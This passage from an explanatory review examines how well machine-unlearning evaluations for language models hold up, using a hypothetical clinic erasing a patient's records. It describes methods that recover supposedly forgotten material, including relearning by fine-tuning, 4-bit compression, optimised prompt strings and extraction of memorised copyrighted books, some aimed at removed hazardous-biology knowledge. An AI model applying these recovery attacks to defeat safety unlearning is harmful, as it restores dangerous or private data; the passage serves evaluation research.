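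*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether someone could infer a missing fact from related ones. The method extracts a network of related facts that the treated model retains, each with a confidence score. A stronger language model then judges whether the missing fact follows from them. It often did, even when the confidence scores were low. But because the stronger model makes the inference, a positive result means that a capable reader could work out the fact from the treated model's answers, not that the treated model would produce it.

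In both kinds of test, a correct answer may come from the retain set, for instance from a letter about Feld's brother that mentions his sister's lithium. The clinic would then have to change the forget set, as with the relative's referral letter described earlier.

### Should related knowledge go too?

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, argue that tests should go beyond the forget set. They distinguish data-level forgetting, where the model should behave as if it had never been trained on certain texts, from knowledge-level forgetting, where it should lose everything it could have learned from them. The first is the usual aim for privacy, and they consider the second the aim in many copyright and safety cases.

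Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it forget one novel that had appeared after the model's original training. A Min-K score, which is meant to detect training texts, showed less forgetting for fan fiction sentences that were further from the novel in the model's internal representation. They take this as a sign that the score is unreliable, since the fan fiction builds on the novel. But they had also trained the model on the fan fiction and did not try to make it forget those texts, so Min-K should give them a high score.

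The main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences. For each forget set, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on that set and used it to write and rephrase sentences. They kept 100 that met three conditions:

- Fine-tuning on the forget set had made the sentence more probable, by at least as much as for the bottom quarter of the forget set's own sentences.
- The sentence was reasonably fluent.
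- Its internal representation was at least 1.5 times as far from the nearest forget-set sentences as those sentences typically were from each other.

They then compared the scores for these surrogate sentences with those for the forget set. They used three models, three forget sets (the novel, toxic comments and hazardous biology), two forgetting methods and seven scores, which makes 126 comparisons. In 77 of them, or 61.1%, the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. Differences that large appeared in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for the biology and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments. In most of the 77 cases, the surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set, but in nine they looked more forgotten.

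This shows that a score on the forget set reveals little about nearby text, but not that the treated models had kept something they should have lost. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel also makes the general style of fantasy more probable, and a model trained only on the other 11 novels would have learned much of that style too. Jia and colleagues did not use such a retain-only model, because they consider it impractical for large models. They report that 90% of the surrogate sentences for the novel fell into topics dominated by the novel rather than by the retain set. This makes a specific link to the novel more likely, but it can't replace a comparison with a retain-only model. A gap could also arise because NPO had pushed the forget set's probability too low.

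*Unlearning That Lasts* takes the opposite approach to neighbouring knowledge. When a model has to forget the *Challenger* disaster, questions about other space missions belong to the retain set, and the test uses missions that did not appear in training. Average accuracy on such related questions was 60.1% before forgetting, 56.0% after JensUn and 44.8% after NPO. The test counts NPO's larger drop as damage, though someone who wanted to remove a whole subject might welcome it.

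The disagreement is about the purpose of forgetting, so better measurement won't settle it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* also attributes the field's conflicting definitions partly to connections between pieces of information. If a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability, the forget set is only a sample of the target, so unlearning must also work on related text. If a publisher wants to stop a model from reproducing one novel, the model may legitimately be able to describe the plot from reviews and write other fantasy. Requiring it to lose these abilities would go beyond undoing the effect of training on the book.

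Feld's request lies between these cases. The model should not give her number or her medicine under any wording, alias or chain of questions, so the indirect tests apply to both. It should still be able to answer questions about lithium, and questions about her brother that his own letters cover. The clinic can ask the treated model and the retain-only model the same questions, sample the same number of answers from each, and investigate any fact about Feld that the treated model gives noticeably more often.

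## How far can the forgetting metrics themselves be trusted?

A clinic that gets good scores on every question about Marta Feld still has to decide whether to trust them. A low score may mean that the model has lost her data, or that the metric misses data the model still has. One way to find out is to test the metric on models already known to have or lack specific data.

### Trying the scores on known models

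Dorna and colleagues did this for 12 metrics, using Llama 3.2 1B and the 20 TOFU authors in the largest forget set. They fine-tuned 30 models that learned the facts about these authors and 30 that did not. A metric could separate the two groups just by reacting to the format of the training text, so they varied the format. Each model in the first group learned either the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. Models in the second group learned about the other 180 authors, and some also learned wrong answers about the 20 or biographies of real celebrities.

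**Faithfulness** is the AUC for telling the groups apart, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

**Robustness** measures whether a verdict of "forgotten" survives changes to the model. Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 models treated with eight forgetting methods. They compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, which adds no knowledge, and computed

Q = min(1, score before compression / score after compression)

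A high score here means that the model still has the knowledge. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after compression, Q is 0.5. (The published definitions of the symbols would reward such a rise, so this version follows the paper's stated aim.)

They also trained the treated models and a retain-only model for one pass on the forget set itself. Any model will learn from that, so they compared how far each score rose:

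R = min(1, rise for the retain-only model / rise for the treated model)

Suppose the retain-only model goes from 0.05 to 0.15 and the treated model from 0.05 to 0.30. Then R is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The treated model regained the facts faster than the other model learned them, which suggests that it still held something the metric had missed. These are the main results, with an overall score based on harmonic means:

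| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Token accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
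| LOSS membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K++ membership test | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranks first because none of its scores is very weak. The loss-based membership test separates the 60 models just as well, but its Q is 0.48, the value a model would get if its score slightly more than doubled after compression. The probability of a paraphrased answer is almost perfectly robust to relearning but is the worst of these metrics at separating the two groups. Robustness is of little use without faithfulness, since a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust.

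Small differences in the table mean little. With 30 models on each side, chance could easily move a faithfulness score of 0.92 by about 0.07 in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent. Each training run supplied two of them, one saved after five passes and one after ten. Yet Dorna and colleagues built the memorisation score in their ranking of forgetting methods from the four metrics with the best overall scores. This included the probability of a paraphrased answer, at 0.73, but excluded ROUGE on paraphrased answers, at 0.72, even though ROUGE had the higher faithfulness score (0.89 against 0.71).

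The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one small model and one set of invented authors. None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had undergone forgetting, so the test shows only that extraction strength can distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that never did. A model that has lost the facts may still be indistinguishable on this metric from one that merely no longer produces them. Each score averages over 400 questions, whereas the clinic may have only a handful about Feld.

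The metrics' robustness scores are also harder to compare, because Dorna and colleagues tested each metric only on models that had forgotten according to that metric and had kept at least 80% of their utility. The set of models therefore differed between metrics. This choice makes sense in practice, since a model that has already failed needs no further test.

In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues also favoured extraction strength. They compared five metrics on Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, with three sizes of forget set and four forgetting methods. The researchers computed each metric before and after four stress tests: manipulative prompts, reading out predictions from the model's middle layers, further training, and replacing 5% of the tokens in the target text. They preferred metrics whose scores before and after each test were strongly correlated. Extraction strength held up best under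 further training and the middle-layer test, while ROUGE-L did worst under further training.

A metric can meet the requirement of high correlation even if its scores change substantially after further training. If three treated models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before further training and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 afterwards, the correlation is 1, although all three have regained much of the text. Their ranking is unchanged, but they no longer appear to have forgotten the text. Dorna and colleagues' comparison with a retain-only model is stricter. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor result may be due to the forgetting method instead of the metric, and that the two are hard to separate. Dorna and colleagues' robustness scores have the same problem.

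### Comparing everything the model might write

Extraction strength still depends on one reference answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that any such score can miss what a model would say in different words. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU's authors, then computed forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is zero.

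Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 when measured with TOFU's usual paraphrased answers, but it was −31.05 when measured with the original answers. The model also still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. (The −31.05 does not reflect a literal probability, because an exact test with one truth ratio for each of 40 questions can't give a p-value below about 10⁻²³.) The example is slightly less damaging to TOFU than it seems, because a forget quality of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, which clearly fails TOFU's own threshold of 0.05. The improvement would mislead only someone who ignored that threshold.

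Cho and colleagues propose comparing the two models' whole output distributions. Their metric, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), is

FADE = average of log(p_R / p_T) over answers from the retain-only model + average of log(p_T / p_R) over answers from the treated model

Here p_R and p_T are the probabilities that the retain-only model and the treated model assign to the same answer. FADE is zero if the models behave identically on the questions asked, and it has no upper limit. Cho and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled answers per question.

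Suppose the clinic asks both models which medicine Feld takes, and only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Retain-only model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Lithium | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The treated model would score as excellent on a test for the word "lithium". But its FADE score is 3.71 (1.94 + 1.77), because it refuses where a model that had not been trained on Feld's letters would usually guess.

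Two retain-only models trained with different random seeds differ slightly, so Cho and colleagues use the FADE between such models as the realistic target. None of the five forgetting methods they tested on TOFU came close to it. Refusal training and NPO levelled off far above the target, while gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further away as unlearning continued. IHL, which some of the same researchers developed, also missed the target, despite nearly perfect forget quality on the 10% forget set.

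One question, about the profession of an invented author's father, shows what went wrong. A retain-only model's top guess was "a professional videographer", with a total loss of 1.2 nats. The loss on that guess was 25.1 after NPO and 1,856 after gradient ascent, so the treated models had stopped making the guesses that a model makes when it never saw the text. But the retain-only models also differed from each other more than one might expect. For "a dietitian", the loss was 3.4 nats with one seed and 10.6 with another, a difference in probability of more than a thousandfold, so a clinic that used FADE would need several retain-only models.

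FADE suits the aim of leaving no trace, but it can miss a rare leak, so it can't replace a direct search for Feld's patient number. If the treated model writes the number in 1% of replies and the retain-only model has a one-in-100-million chance of guessing it, the leak adds only 0.01 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to FADE. Changes in ordinary phrasing could easily add more. A sample of 100 replies would also have a 37% chance of not containing the number. FADE also penalises refusals, even though a clinic may want them.

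### Why compression can undo forgetting

Developers often compress a finished model so that it needs less memory, a step called quantisation. The program rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, give the spacing for a group of weights as

s = largest absolute weight / 2^(N − 1)

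where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

Suppose a forgetting method changes one weight from 0.23 to 0.24. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.2, so compression erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, so most of the change survives. Forgetting methods are vulnerable to this because developers usually make very small changes to spare the retain set. If rounding erases nearly all of them, the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the untreated model.

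Rounding does not erase every small change, though. A weight of 0.245 rounds to 0.2, but after the same increase it becomes 0.255 and rounds to 0.3. With a spacing of 0.1, roughly one weight in ten would round to a different value, and compression would enlarge the change in those weights tenfold. Compression's effect on a whole model is therefore hard to predict from the size of the changes alone.

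Abitante and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 4-bit compression could return a treated model to its state before forgetting. Abitante's group tries to avoid this with LoRA, the low-rank correction described earlier as a way to prevent memorisation. They use a much higher learning rate to train the correction to forget, then add it to the weights before compression. They do this to concentrate the forgetting in changes large enough to survive rounding.

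They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MUSE's two collections. These are the results for NPO with training on the retain set:

| Collection | Weights trained | Verbatim score, full precision | Verbatim score, 4 bits | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | All | 54.6 | 41.2 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| *Harry Potter* | LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| News | All | 26.9 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 44.0 |
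| News | LoRA | 46.4 | 37.8 | 48.6 | 46.4 |

LoRA preserved utility better after compression, but there is no sign in the table that compression brought the text back, with or without LoRA. Across all six methods that changed every weight, the verbatim score never rose by more than 0.4 points after compression to 4 bits, and it often fell. Since the problem did not appear without LoRA, this experiment can't establish that LoRA solves it. On the news articles, the LoRA version also forgot less than the version without it.

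Abitante and colleagues highlight another result on *Harry Potter*. For gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions, LoRA moved privacy leakage at 4 bits from −25.7 to −5.9. It made a similar difference at full precision, from −24.7 to −3.7, so the benefit seems to come from training with LoRA, not from better resistance to rounding.

Dorna and colleagues similarly found that compression barely affected extraction strength or ROUGE, which depend on the model's top choices, but changed probability-based scores much more. A clinic should therefore run both kinds of test on the compressed file it intends to use. If it publishes the uncompressed file, it should also test a compressed copy, since anyone who downloads the file can compress it.

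### Recovered or taught again?

After unlearning, further training often makes a model produce the supposedly forgotten facts again. Many researchers take this as proof that the model still contained them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that the further training may have taught the model the facts or how to guess them.

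In some cases hidden knowledge is the more natural explanation. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested a model that had undergone RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The model answered 29.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, compared with 64.4% before RMU. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions.

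Feng and colleagues then tested a model with nothing to recover, Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned the model on up to 500 of the questions. Accuracy on the rest rose considerably, even though Feng and colleagues describe each question as being about a different person. Presumably the right options share patterns that a model can learn, such as a typical style. If a treated model improved in the same way, a tester could mistake the improvement for returning memories.

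They make a similar argument about prompts. One kind of attack automatically searches for a 100-token string that makes a treated model answer better when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. The right answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could contain those answers.

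This calculation shows only how much the string could hold. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others. To test whether a string can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the questions and used that copy to search for a string. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that it injected knowledge, but it may instead have helped the original model use biology it already knew, since that model had never undergone forgetting. We therefore can't tell where the knowledge came from just by seeing accuracy rise after such an attack.

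The measured score also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With an optimised string, a treated model scored 53.9% when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Similarly, after further training, models recovered their original accuracy when the tester scored the letters, but not when the tester scored the full text of the options. This gap was especially clear after NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used for forgetting. An evaluation that covers only one format could therefore overstate or understate how much knowledge remains.

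Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information a test puts into the model, and test several answer formats. They also suggest treating a positive result from a memorisation detector, such as the search for a prompt shorter than the text it produces, as proof that forgetting failed. That advice is risky because a relaxed version of this search, described earlier, also succeeded on text the model could not have memorised. Cooper and colleagues also found that the released program's criterion for success was too lenient. In 11 of 16 runs, greedy decoding from a prompt marked as successful did not reproduce the target.

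A retain-only model helps to settle whether further training recovers stored text or teaches it anew. If it gains as much from that training as the treated model does, the gain is no evidence of stored text. Dorna and colleagues' relearning score uses this comparison, which has two limits. Training on the whole forget set teaches both models the answers directly, so only a difference in learning speed can show what was already stored. A treated model with damaged weights might also learn slowly, which would mask any text it still stores.

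For a better test, the clinic could further train both models on other patients' letters, with every mention of Feld removed, and then check whether they produce her patient number. Those letters couldn't teach a model a random eight-digit number, so if the treated model now produces it, the number must have been in the weights already. The test is less conclusive for lithium, which a model might infer from what it has learned about similar patients, so the clinic would have to compare how often the two models name the drug.

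### Books that came back after fine-tuning

The largest demonstration of text returning after further training used commercial models that had been through the usual training to behave as an assistant but had not been made to forget anything. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The models reproduced long passages from some of the books, even though the fine-tuning data included none of them.

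Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4% by the study's five-word measure, and its longest run was 26 words. Coverage was far higher after fine-tuning, but most of it came from short runs:

| Fine-tuning data | Average coverage | Share from runs of 5–9 words | Share from runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 1.7% |
| Books by a different author | 48.5% | 76.6% | 5.6% |

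If only runs of 50 words or more counted, the average for the second row would fall from 48.5% to roughly 2.7%. But for GPT-4o, runs of that length covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

Fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami brought back text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results, as did Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long runs of such text. Liu and colleagues infer from these comparisons that fine-tuning reactivates what the model had already memorised, and that it does so when the fine-tuning text resembles material from the original training.

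Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check, because its developer published versions from before and after assistant training. Coverage of the tested books reached 92.0% in the earlier version and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the later one. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The short runs inflate all these figures, but the comparison supports the view that assistant training had mostly hidden the text. A publisher that tested only the later version would have badly underestimated how much of the text was in the weights.

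Feng and colleagues' objection is weak for the long runs. The longest is more than 460 consecutive words from another author's book, which a model could not learn from any amount of training on Murakami. The objection is stronger for runs of five to nine words, because the prompts may supply some of the words.

Cooper and colleagues include Liu and colleagues' study in their July 2026 criticism of uncalibrated extraction claims, with the objections described earlier about short matches, leading prompts and missing controls. Liu and colleagues report two checks for chance matches. One compares the tested books with unrelated books, and the other compares them with outputs generated for those unrelated books. They say the level of chance matching is well below their main results. But outputs about an unrelated book come from prompts about a different plot, so these checks can't measure how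 many matching words come from describing the right plot in the prompt.

Another of Liu and colleagues' results is better evidence against that explanation, at least for longer runs. Of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a part of the book other than the one its prompt described. The share was 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A description of one scene is unlikely to supply more than 20 consecutive words of another.
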